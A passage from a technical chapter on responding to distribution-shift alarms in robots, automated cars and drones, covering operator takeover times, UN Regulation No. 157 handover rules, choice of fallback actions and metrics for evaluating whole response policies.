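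The lower figure, however, assumes that failures are independent. Suppose 5% of tests still fail on a road where the classifier works well, but half of all failures are followed by another, perhaps because of tunnels. A run of failures then starts in 2.5% of windows, and a quarter of these runs reach three failures. If each run that reaches three raises one alarm, each robot raises 5.6 false alarms an hour, and ten robots raise 56. Before deployment, the designer should therefore count alarms on continuous recorded drives instead of multiplying error rates.

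An hourly average also hides alarms that arrive together. If an operator needs 2 minutes for each alarm and 6 arrive at random in an hour, there is an 18% chance that another will arrive while the operator is handling a given alarm. Real shifts make delays worse because they affect many robots at once. If ten cars drive into the same fog at once, the last will wait 18 minutes for the operator. Grouping the alarms as "fog on Mill Road, 10 cars" lets the operator diagnose the fog once, but each car may still need a separate decision.

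Abraham and colleagues suggest tuning the alert thresholds to an intervention budget, the amount of human attention available. If several drones send alerts at once, their system would rank the alerts and let the lower-ranked drones act autonomously until the operator is free. This is reasonable for a drone deciding whether to follow a possible sighting, but a robot that may have lost its ability to detect people should instead switch to a restricted mode that is safe for as long as it might have to wait.

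Even at a modest rate, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If each robot meets harmful fog once in 50 hours, ten robots produce one real alarm every 5 hours. If the ten together also produce about one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in six is real.

Hospitals provide some evidence of how people respond when most alarms are false or need no action. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when the previous two hours had exposed them to more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so a busy shift might explain part of the delay.

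Results from air traffic control are more encouraging. In a 2009 paper, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts about possible aircraft conflicts. About 45% were false, but they found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they were already watching the traffic. A remote operator who looks at a car only when it sends an alert lacks that independent view, so I expect the hospital result to be the better guide.

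### How long people need to take over

SafeML II assumes that the driver has enough time to decide. Aslansefat and colleagues concede that the procedure can't be used when time is short, and they leave reaction times to later research. The junction example in the previous section used a placeholder of 5 seconds for the alarm and the driver's response.

Experiments suggest that 5 seconds is too short. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. People respond faster when they can see a hazard, so these times apply better to a fog warning than to an emergency stop.

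A person who has taken control of a car may still need time to understand the traffic. In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Estimates of position stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but estimates of speed were still improving at 20. The participants watched on a monitor, much as a remote operator would after a sudden alert from a car. A real operator also has to deal with video delay and may be busy with another vehicle.

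If the driver needs 10 seconds, the car in the junction example stops after 312 metres, 62 metres past the start of the junction. It can stop in time only if it calls the driver and starts slowing to 30 km/h at the first failed test, in which case it needs about 234 of the 250 metres. Waiting for even one retest at 30 km/h raises the total to 271 metres.

Calling the driver at the first failure would bring back the 45 false alarms an hour. SafeML II's assumption therefore holds at this junction only with an alarm rate that few drivers would tolerate. The restricted state avoids this problem because the car stops at mapped junctions by itself, whether or not the driver has responded.

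A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little time there can be to alert an operator. Abraham and colleagues recount how an Uber test car detected a woman about 6 seconds before hitting her, then classified her as an unknown object, a vehicle and finally a bicycle. The system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the operator. An alert at 1.3 seconds would almost certainly have come too late. The changing classifications might have justified an earlier alert, but a shift test with a 4-second window would have used most of the time available.

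### UN Regulation No. 157 and the 2026 rules

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets minimum times for one kind of handover. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation therefore wouldn't apply to the sign reader on Mill Road, but its sequence is a useful model. The version in force since January 2023 requires the following steps:

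- The system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, using a visual signal and either sound or vibration. It also suspends films and other activities on the car's screens.
- After 4 seconds at the latest, it escalates the demand and adds vibration if the car is moving.
- If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began.

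At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. The system has to keep driving during that time, and although it may slow down, it normally may not stop. In a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation, so the driver would usually still have the full 10 seconds if a camera fogged up.

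The regulation lists bad weather as an unplanned event, for which the system must issue the demand "upon detection". Its definitions don't cover statistical tests. A manufacturer that waits for three failed windows would have to argue that detection happens at the third failure and show that the car stays safe until then.

The car must also check in advance that someone can respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or use of the controls, have appeared in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is judged unavailable, the car gives a warning, followed by a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. This makes a 10-second limit more plausible, since a sleeping driver should trigger a warning before fog arrives. The limit is a design requirement, though, and doesn't prove that drivers can regain full awareness in 10 seconds.

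The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes, and a parallel UN Regulation provisionally numbered 185. A United Nations notice (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

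The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the new rules as relying more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that depends on remote operators should therefore expect to defend the operators' response times with its own evidence.

### People beside the robot

Some people at risk have no screen on which to read an alert. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a factory cell in which an overhead camera tracks a worker and a robot arm. The software draws a box around each and classifies the situation as safe, potentially dangerous or dangerous by how much the boxes overlap. The system can then slow the robot or warn the worker.

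This warning depends on the perception model that a shift would make less reliable. The software discards any detection with a confidence below 80%. If changed lighting lowers the worker's score to 70%, the worker's box disappears, so there is no overlap and the rule could class the situation as safe. Wang and colleagues note that a stream of images compensates for a miss in a single frame, but it wouldn't compensate for a shift that lasts all afternoon. They also warn that the system isn't certified for industrial use and shouldn't be the only protection. If the shift test fails, the cell should slow the arm and switch on a warning light, even if the model hasn't detected anyone.

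*Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops the robot when a camera detects a hand near its knife. The robot also estimates how uncertain it is about its last cut from how far the meat moved, and shows this to workers with a separate set of LEDs. Twenty robotics and meat-processing experts tried the system and generally preferred it to existing alternatives. Their preference doesn't show that workers notice the lights in time. A light about the quality of a cut should also look different from one warning that the camera may not see a worker's hand.

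On farms, people may be further away and may not know that a robot is coming. The Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems developed human-aware navigation for Thorvald robots, which work on soft-fruit farms. It reported that it was adding the project's risk-reduction strategies to the software of robots in commercial use. The project also studied injuries from robots that treat crops with ultraviolet light. These robots can harm people without touching them, so a robot that can no longer detect people reliably should turn off its lamp as well as sound a warning.

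### When nobody answers

The robot must track the deadline on its own clock, because a control room that has lost its connection can't tell the robot that time has run out. The times below follow Regulation No. 157 where it gives a figure. The 2-second receipt time is illustrative.

| Time since the alarm | Driver in the car | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Light and sound | Alarm at the assigned desk |
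| 2 s | No change | If the desk hasn't confirmed receipt, fallback starts |
| 4 s | Vibration and a stronger warning | Alarm also goes to a second operator |
| 10 s | Fallback starts | Fallback starts |

Passing the alarm to a second operator must not restart the response timer. Otherwise, operators in a busy control room could keep passing the alarm to one another while the car kept driving.

Pressing an "acknowledge" button may silence the sound, but it shouldn't stop the timer, since people can press a button without looking at the road. Under Regulation No. 157, when a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand, the system has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, before it switches off. The equivalent for a remote operator would be to take control or choose a specific action.

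To fit these rules, the five-state policy should raise its alarm deadline from 5 to 10 seconds. It should also let the driver take over during the fallback action, as Regulation No. 157 does. The earlier pseudocode accepts only a reset after the car has stopped.

The third change is to the CLEAR button, which returns the car to the restricted state. If the fog persists, the next test fails about 4.5 seconds later and the alarm sounds again. A driver who keeps clearing it could hear several hundred alarms in an hour for the same fog. Clearing should therefore silence moderate-distance alarms for, say, two minutes, while the car stays in the restricted state. A distance above 0.40 or a lost camera should still raise a new alarm immediately.

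## Choosing a fallback action

If the driver doesn't answer in time, the five-state policy stops the car. This is reasonable on Mill Road, where traffic is slow and following drivers have room to brake. On a faster road, or for a different robot, stopping could cause the accident that the monitor was meant to prevent. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor flags a learned component as unreliable. Carrying on as before is one of those actions, so the robot can't avoid the choice by doing nothing.

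### A stop in a factory, on a motorway and in flight

In a factory cell, stopping is usually the best response. An arm that isn't moving can't strike anyone, and the work can wait until somebody has cleaned the camera lens. However, an arm that stops while pressing a worker against a bench keeps the worker trapped, and an arm that loses power may drop its load.

A car that stops in its lane on a motorway becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres to stop. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, that driver will hit the stopped car at roughly 100 km/h. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car must know where its lane ends and whether the shoulder is empty. If the camera normally supplies this information, pulling over depends on the same component that has just failed its test.

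A drone can stop and hover, but hovering drains the battery. If it switches off its motors at 50 metres, it hits the ground after about 3 seconds at over 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Landing is safer if the ground below is clear. Sinha and colleagues use this case to show that a fallback can add a new hazard, since a drone with limited sensing might land on a busy road.

### Three tests for a fallback

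A designer can check each candidate action against three requirements:

- The robot can reach it from its present state, given its speed, position and remaining battery.
- It doesn't depend on the distrusted perception.
- The developers have checked it in the conditions that trigger it.

Developers can easily miss the third requirement because they tend to test a fallback on the same clear days as everything else. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers can't assume safety guarantees will hold once a system leaves the operating conditions its designers specified. A failed shift test often means the system has left those conditions, so a manoeuvre that worked in clear weather still needs testing in fog.

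| Fallback | Reachable if | Information it still needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm stops and holds | It can stop before touching the worker | Joint positions | Whether it could trap someone |
| Car stops in its lane | The road ahead is longer than its stopping distance | Speed and lane position | Whether following drivers can see it in fog |
| Car pulls onto the shoulder | There is a shoulder nearby | Lane position and obstacles | Whether lidar or radar works in this fog |
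| Drone returns to base | The battery will last | Position and a clear route | Whether it can make headway in strong wind |
| Drone opens a parachute | It is high enough for the parachute to open | Height | Whether wind could carry it onto a road |

Sometimes no action meets all three requirements, and the designer has to restrict where the robot operates. For example, a drone whose only fallback is a parachute would have to stay away from motorways. Ranking the bad options at the moment of failure is a poor substitute, because by then the robot has less information and less time.

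### Conditional certificates on the SESAME drones

SESAME, a European research project on multi-robot systems, provides the most detailed example of a SafeML monitor connected to several fallbacks. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the monitor's use on three drones that search a disaster area for people. The SafeML result for each window of camera images affects the drone's action only indirectly, as one input to a network of conditional safety certificates, which the project calls ConSerts.

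A conditional certificate is a guarantee that holds as long as certain conditions are met. One certificate covers camera navigation and depends on the camera's health and the SafeML result. Another covers GPS and depends on signal quality and a cyber-attack detector. A third covers positioning by radio contact with nearby drones. Together they determine how accurately the drone can navigate. A separate component, SafeDrones, estimates the reliability of the propulsion, communication and energy systems.

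Each drone's top-level certificate selects an action based on both navigation accuracy and reliability. The accuracy levels and actions below come from the project, but the pairings between them are simplified for illustration.

| Navigation error | System reliability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m | High | Continue, and accept other drones' tasks |
| Below 0.75 m | Medium | Continue |
| Below 1 m | Medium | Hold position until the problem clears |
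| Below 1 m | Low | Return to base or land |
| No condition met | Any | Emergency landing |

The last row is the default. Without it, the drone might have no instruction when evidence is missing.

With this arrangement, the drone doesn't have to land every time a shift test fails. Suppose haze makes the camera images unlike the training data while GPS still works well. The drone loses its certificate for camera navigation but keeps the one for GPS, so it can keep flying safely. If a cyber-attack then makes GPS unreliable, the same SafeML result matters much more, because the camera can no longer replace GPS.

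A mission-level decider then collects the results from all three drones. It determines whether they can finish as planned, whether the capable drones should take over another drone's tasks, or whether the mission can't be completed. Redistributing tasks works well for a faulty battery but less well for fog, which may leave all three drones unable to take on extra work.

The certificates also don't fully justify the default of landing. A drone that meets none of the conditions may have neither a position estimate nor a reliable camera, yet it has to land somewhere. Nikolaou and colleagues describe no separate check that the ground below is free of people or traffic. A designer could store approved landing sites before the flight and make sure the drone can always reach one without its camera.

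### When to scan an area again

A drone could fly safely but still pass over a survivor and report an empty area if its person detector is unreliable. SESAME handles this with a risk model called SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment). The model uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to estimate how serious it would be to miss a person in the current situation. The drone scans the area again immediately if detection is uncertain and a miss would be serious, and moves on to its next task if the risk is low.

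Suppose haze gives a drone's detector a 40% chance of missing a person. If there is a 30% chance that someone is lying beside a collapsed house, the chance that someone is there and the drone misses them is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. In an open field where the chance that someone is there is 0.5%, the result is 0.2%. The detector is equally unreliable in both places, but a second scan is worth doing at the house and probably not in the field.

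A second scan is worth much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If the person isn't visible from the drone's current height, another pass at that height will miss them too. The rescan should therefore use a lower altitude, a different angle or a thermal camera, and the drone needs enough battery to complete it and return.

### The 91% and 99.8% results

Nikolaou and colleagues report an availability of 91% and a search accuracy of 99.8%. Neither figure measures how well the drones respond to repeated failures of a shift test.

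The availability figure comes from a battery fault. One of the three drones overheated 250 seconds into a mission of about 510 seconds, and its charge fell from 80% to 40%. Without the SESAME software, the drone returned immediately for a battery replacement estimated to take 60 seconds. With the software, it continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, at about the time the mission ended. Availability was about 91% with the software and 80% without it.

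SafeML did not contribute to this decision. The result depends heavily on the failure threshold. A drone that waits for a 90% probability of failure before starting an emergency landing may no longer be able to complete one. A lower threshold would be safer but reduce availability. It is also unclear how availability was calculated, since the drone with the software scored 91% even though it finished its mission without interruption.

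When the drone flew at a higher altitude, the uncertainty reported by SafeML, SINADRA and a third tool, DeepKnowledge, exceeded a 90% threshold. The drone then descended, uncertainty fell to about 75%, and search accuracy reached 99.8%. This supports flying lower when images are doubtful, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't report accuracy at the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

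The uncertainty value is also not a probability of error. A detector with 75% uncertainty was right 99.8% of the time, but a 75% probability of error would mean it was right only about a quarter of the time.

The drone needed only one change of altitude. The experiment didn't include a shift that persisted after the descent, an operator who failed to answer, or a move from holding position to landing, so it didn't test the steps that an escalation policy adds.

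A third experiment did end in a fallback landing, although a cyber-attack triggered it. False messages sent one drone off its route. The security monitor detected the attack, and the certificates switched the drone to collaborative localisation, which let it land without GPS. In this method, neighbouring drones work out the drone's position using colour cameras, a learned object detector and distance estimates from single images. In fog, this fallback could fail for the same reason as the camera navigation it is meant to replace.

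### Switching to a verified backup controller

Another approach is to prepare one trusted fallback and prove that the robot can always switch to it in time. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe a programming framework that does this by pairing two controllers. The advanced controller is fast but unverified, and the safe controller is slower but comes with a proof that it will keep the robot out of danger. A decision module checks the robot's state at a fixed interval, Δ, and switches to the safe controller if

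$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{\text{safe}}$$

s is the current state, φ_safe is the set of safe states, and Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) contains every state the robot could enter within two intervals under any control commands. The module's check covers two intervals because one interval may pass before the next check, and the safe controller must run before the robot leaves the safe set.

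For example, a drone with a top speed of 5 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the drone can travel up to 1 metre in two intervals. The module should therefore switch controllers when a wall is 3.5 metres ahead. The advanced controller takes over again only after the drone enters a smaller set of states with a larger safety margin, which provides hysteresis.

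This design is useful for a shift monitor because the safe controller must work from every state in the safe set. If the advanced controller always keeps the robot inside that set, a failed shift test can trigger the fallback at any moment. The designer would add the failed test as a second condition for switching.

The proof requires a trustworthy estimate of the robot's state, which Desai and colleagues assume. They also tested in a simplified world without wind, where all obstacles were fixed and known in advance. If the drone normally estimates its position with the distrusted camera, the safe controller needs another source, such as GPS. Otherwise, a proof that the drone will stay away from walls is of little use, because the drone's estimate of its distance from them may be wrong.

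On one simulated course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but it sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with both. In a 104-hour simulation, the safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, while the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case, the decision module had switched controllers correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough. A proof about the control rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the computer will carry it out in time. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes, but no one has tested this yet.

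### Emergency landing compared with a parachute

A drone over a city can't rely on a single fallback trajectory, because the safest landing place depends on what is below. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compares stopping the motors and opening a parachute on the spot with first using the camera to find a better place and opening the parachute there.

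Their system works in four steps:

1. A neural network labels each part of a reduced-size image as road, building, tree, person, car or another category.
2. The software finds areas with no road, car or building nearby and ranks them by hazard.
3. A monitor examines the best candidate again at full resolution and rejects it if the network now finds something unsafe there.
4. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens its parachute without moving.

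The team tested the system on 70 labelled images taken about 50 metres above several cities, then repeated the test with artificial fog, motion blur and other faults. Each landing place received a hazard score between 0 and 1. Any place that contained a road, car or building scored 1, and no other place could score above 0.5. The table gives the average reduction in hazard compared with opening the parachute immediately, using the full-resolution monitor. (The paper's formulas subtract the scores in the opposite order, which would make every improvement negative.)

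| Condition | Reduction from choosing a site | Further reduction from the monitor | Total | Unsafe sites the monitor accepted | Safe sites it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.502 | 0.144 | 0.646 | 18% | 11% |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.099 | 0.426 | 34% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.026 | 0.347 | 6% | 51% |

Choosing a landing site was better than deploying the parachute immediately in every condition. A hazard score can't fall below 0, so immediate deployment must have averaged at least 0.646 on clear images. Given how the scores work, at least 29% of the immediate landing places must have contained a road, car or building, so deploying immediately can be a bad choice even when the parachute works perfectly.

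The results were less reassuring in fog, where the total benefit fell by about a third and the monitor accepted 34% of the unsafe sites it examined. The monitor uses the same neural network as the site selector, so it doesn't meet the requirement for independent perception. Extra resolution gives the network more detail but doesn't remove the fog. Guerin and colleagues conclude that existing monitors aren't robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems.

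The comparison has other limitations. The camera pointed forward at 45 degrees and didn't show the ground directly under the drone, so the team used the bottom centre of each image as a substitute for the immediate landing place. The scoring also treats people as less hazardous to land on than trees, because a parachute slows the drone and a tree may hide something worse, but an assessor might reasonably disagree. Finally, a drone can use the chosen site only if it can still fly there, whereas the parachute works after a motor failure.

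A more elaborate monitor, which estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off, did little to help. In fog, it reduced hazard by exactly as much as the simple monitor. It took between 29 and 41 seconds per image, compared with about half a second for the simple monitor, and a drone with a failing battery may not have 30 seconds to wait.

When a shift test triggers the landing, the drone could first try the last suitable site it found before the test failed. It would need to know its position without the camera, and a vehicle may have parked there since, but the network would at least have identified the site from images similar to its training data.

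### Fallbacks chosen by foundation models

All of these systems choose from actions their designers prepared. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, might recognise situations that nobody anticipated and suggest a suitable response. Their main drawback here is that they are slow. If a model takes 2 seconds to produce an instruction, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

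AESOP, which Rohan Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a fast detector and a slow language model. The detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions of normal ones. If the scene looks unusual, the language model decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several prepared fallbacks. Meanwhile, the planner keeps every option reachable. For instance, a drone with two possible landing places would not fly so far towards one that it could no longer reach the other.

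FORTRESS, published by Milan Ganai and colleagues in 2025, does more of the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, a model that handles images and text identifies fallback goals and ways the robot might fail. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner generates a route to one of the goals that avoids dangerous areas. Ganai and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a drone, and found that it classified safe and unsafe situations more accurately than a slow model queried at the moment of failure.

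Preparing goals in advance also helps in fog, because the model can choose them while the images are still clear. But a roof that was empty two minutes ago may be occupied now. Generated routes are also harder to check before deployment than a fixed set of manoeuvres. The planner can confirm that a route is physically possible, but it can't confirm the language model's judgement that the destination is safe.

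*AutoAgent0* (2026) includes an independent test of an AESOP-style system for driving. On 160 simulated routes, many with unusual obstacles or events, the original driving model succeeded on 63.8%. Adding the adapted AESOP lowered the success rate to 48.8%, apparently because it intervened too often and the car stopped making progress. Giving it more recovery manoeuvres raised the rate to 61.3%. These results are weak evidence against AESOP itself, because the developers of a competing system built the adaptation and ran each route only once.

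### Braking and recovery in driving systems of 2026

The competing system also uses a foundation model, but only after a rule-based checker has rejected all of the driving model's proposed paths. The foundation model can then choose to brake, creep forward, steer around an obstacle or reverse. The checker tests each manoeuvre the foundation model proposes and returns the reason for any rejection, so the foundation model can adjust the manoeuvre or choose another.

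The developers added these parts one at a time. A conservative fallback handled rejected paths until they added the recovery manoeuvres.

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With the path checker | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With better scene information as well | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 14.5 |

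Better scene information improved both success and safety. The recovery manoeuvres helped more cars finish their routes but nearly tripled collisions, because a car that moves past an obstacle can hit something a stationary car would avoid. A delivery company might prefer the last row, while a safety assessor could reasonably prefer the one above it. The policy should state which kind of failure matters more before anyone compares fallbacks by success rate.

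Having more manoeuvres available did not help when the software picked one at random. The success rate was 73.0% and collisions rose to 21 per 100 routes, both worse than with the conservative fallback. The checker also depends on the system's own detectors. Replacing their output with perfect information from the simulator raised success from 83.4% to 90.3%, so a shift that affected those detectors would probably undermine the checker too. The foundation model takes seconds to respond, so a real car would need to start slowing down before the answer arrived.

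A simpler fallback can fail because it has too few options. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose planners gave faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Their monitor predicted the effects of each command several steps ahead and replaced bad ones with a fallback that slowed the car and kept it in its lane. Over 108 runs, this raised mission success from 44% to 73%. With a conventional backup controller, which checked only for immediate driving hazards, mission success stayed at 44%.

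The monitor's fallback activated in all 30 failed runs but didn't save the mission. Dense traffic was present in 21 of these runs, and 24 included a failure of basic driving safety. Detection was late or absent in only 9, so a better fallback would probably have helped more than a more sensitive monitor. The faults were in the planner's commands, not its perception, but a car that slows in its lane in response to fog would face the same traffic.

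Acting earlier also improved results substantially. When Tsai and Hariri set the monitor to look one step ahead, 52% of missions succeeded and the fallback activated about 17 times per run. Looking four steps ahead raised success to 72% and reduced activations to about 5, because the monitor rejected bad commands while the car still had room to recover.

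## Testing the whole response policy

The response policy acts on failed shift tests, which don't reliably indicate perception errors. The sign reader may work well on an overcast morning that fails the test, yet misread a clean sign in sunshine that passes it. The policy would then interrupt safe driving on the overcast morning and not respond to the misread sign, no matter how carefully the designer had set its thresholds and deadlines.

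### Shift versus error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, raise this objection against out-of-distribution detection in general. They argue that a monitor's job is to reject wrong predictions, and that unfamiliar input is only a proxy for them. Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. When they brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 in three steps, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but there is no clear step at which the photographs become unfamiliar.

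To test how good a stand-in it is, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They could do this because they had assembled the unfamiliar images themselves. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar ones: three with classes the network had never seen, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios.

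The perfect detector should do best on unseen classes, where the network is always wrong. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many correct predictions. The ranking of six real monitors by unfamiliar images caught didn't match their ranking by errors caught.

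They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out of the data that define "normal". For a monitor that draws a box around the training data, leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. Doing so would matter much less for a shift test. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and removing that many can't move a reference curve by more than 0.0025.

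A shift test checks whether the robot is still in the conditions for which its developers validated it. If they measured 98% accuracy on clear days, an assessor can't use that figure to estimate accuracy in fog. The classifier may still be right in fog, but nobody has shown that it is.

The experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* supports both the objection and the reply. It added two kinds of monitor to a network trained to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An input monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training data. A model monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's results.

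| Test images | Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Input | 20% | 19% |
| Unaltered | Model | 20% | 8% |
| Lightest fog | Input | 37% | 41% |
| Lightest fog | Model | 21% | 10% |
| Heaviest fog | Input | 96% | 94% |
| Heaviest fog | Model | 27% | 13% |

The input monitor could hardly distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, but it detected heavy fog very well. The network's error rate rose only moderately, from 20% on unaltered images to 29% in the heaviest fog. If the developers never validated the network in fog, rejecting nearly all images with heavy fog is a reasonable precaution. If they later validate it and find the accuracy acceptable, they should add foggy images to the reference set so that such images no longer fail the test.

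Responding to a failed distribution-shift test doesn't help with errors on familiar data, so the robot needs another safeguard for those, such as a model monitor or a second sensor. But added safeguards can also reject correct outputs. When the team combined both monitors with a third that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the three caught about 48% of the errors on unaltered images but rejected 39% of the correct outputs. According to the paper, this loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

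### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An assessor therefore needs to know what the policy does for the robot and the people around it, in addition to how often the shift test fails. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this. They start from two scores for each situation, a safety return $R^S$ and a mission return $R^M$, which add up how safe the system is from then on and how much of its task it completes. If f is the perception component alone, (f, m) is the same component with a monitor, and f\* is a perfect component, then the averages over all situations are

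$$\text{safety gain} = \overline{R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \overline{R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \overline{R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}}$$

Adding the first two cancels the monitored system's term and leaves the hazard without a monitor. The sum should therefore be the same for every monitor tested on the same data, so an assessor can use it to check published tables quickly.

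The result depends heavily on what is counted. One team used CARLA to simulate a car and a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels. The monitor checked for low contrast and for detections that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The car made an emergency stop whenever the monitor found an anomaly. The team scored the monitor first on individual images and then on whole runs.

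| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rejected few good images. By the second, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%. Runs lasted up to 220 frames and ended at the first alarm, so even a low false-alarm rate per image could stop most of them early. The safety result is also somewhat overstated, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

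A false alarm can also reduce safety. In the same paper, the team rescored the drone-landing monitor described in the previous section. Its safety gain was 0.805 when they counted unsafe sites rejected, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no better option than opening its parachute on the spot, and in some cases the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

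### Two policies on 1,000 invented episodes

The same measures can compare whole policies if m stands for everything from the shift test to the fallback action. In an invented example, a tester runs the sign reader through 1,000 simulated drives. In 100 of them, harmful fog would cause a hazardous event if the car carried on as normal. The other 900 are harmless. One policy raises an alarm at the first failed test, and the other waits for two failed retests. Each drive's safety score is 0 if a hazardous event occurs and 1 otherwise. Its mission score is 0 if the policy interrupts the drive unnecessarily and 1 otherwise.

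| Policy | Hazards prevented | Hazards remaining | Unnecessary interruptions | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 92 | 8 | 180 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.180 |
| Two failed retests | 70 | 30 | 9 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

Neither policy is better on every measure. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many unnecessary interruptions are as bad as one missed hazard. If that number is c, the total harm from the two policies, measured in unnecessary interruptions, is 8c + 180 and 30c + 9.

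| Cost of a missed hazard, in interruptions | First failure | Two failed retests | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 39 | Two failed retests |
| 5 | 220 | 159 | Two failed retests |
| 10 | 260 | 309 | First failure |
| 100 | 980 | 3,009 | First failure |

The two policies are equally good when c is about 7.8. A missed stop sign is surely worse than eight needless alarms, so the first policy is better at the test set's rate of harmful fog, one drive in ten. But testers include extra fog so that they have enough of it to measure its effects. If harmful fog occurs in one real drive in 1,000, and the policies otherwise perform as before, the break-even value of c rises to about 860. Before choosing a policy, the designer should therefore reweight the results to match the conditions the robot will meet.

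The table also assumes that unnecessary interruptions are harmless. If more than about 13% of them caused a hazardous event, for example by stopping the car in fast traffic, the first-failure policy would produce more hazards than the other policy. The five-state policy, which slows the car after a first failure, may avoid much of this problem, and a tester can add it to the comparison as a third row.

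### The 2025 fuzzy-monitor comparison

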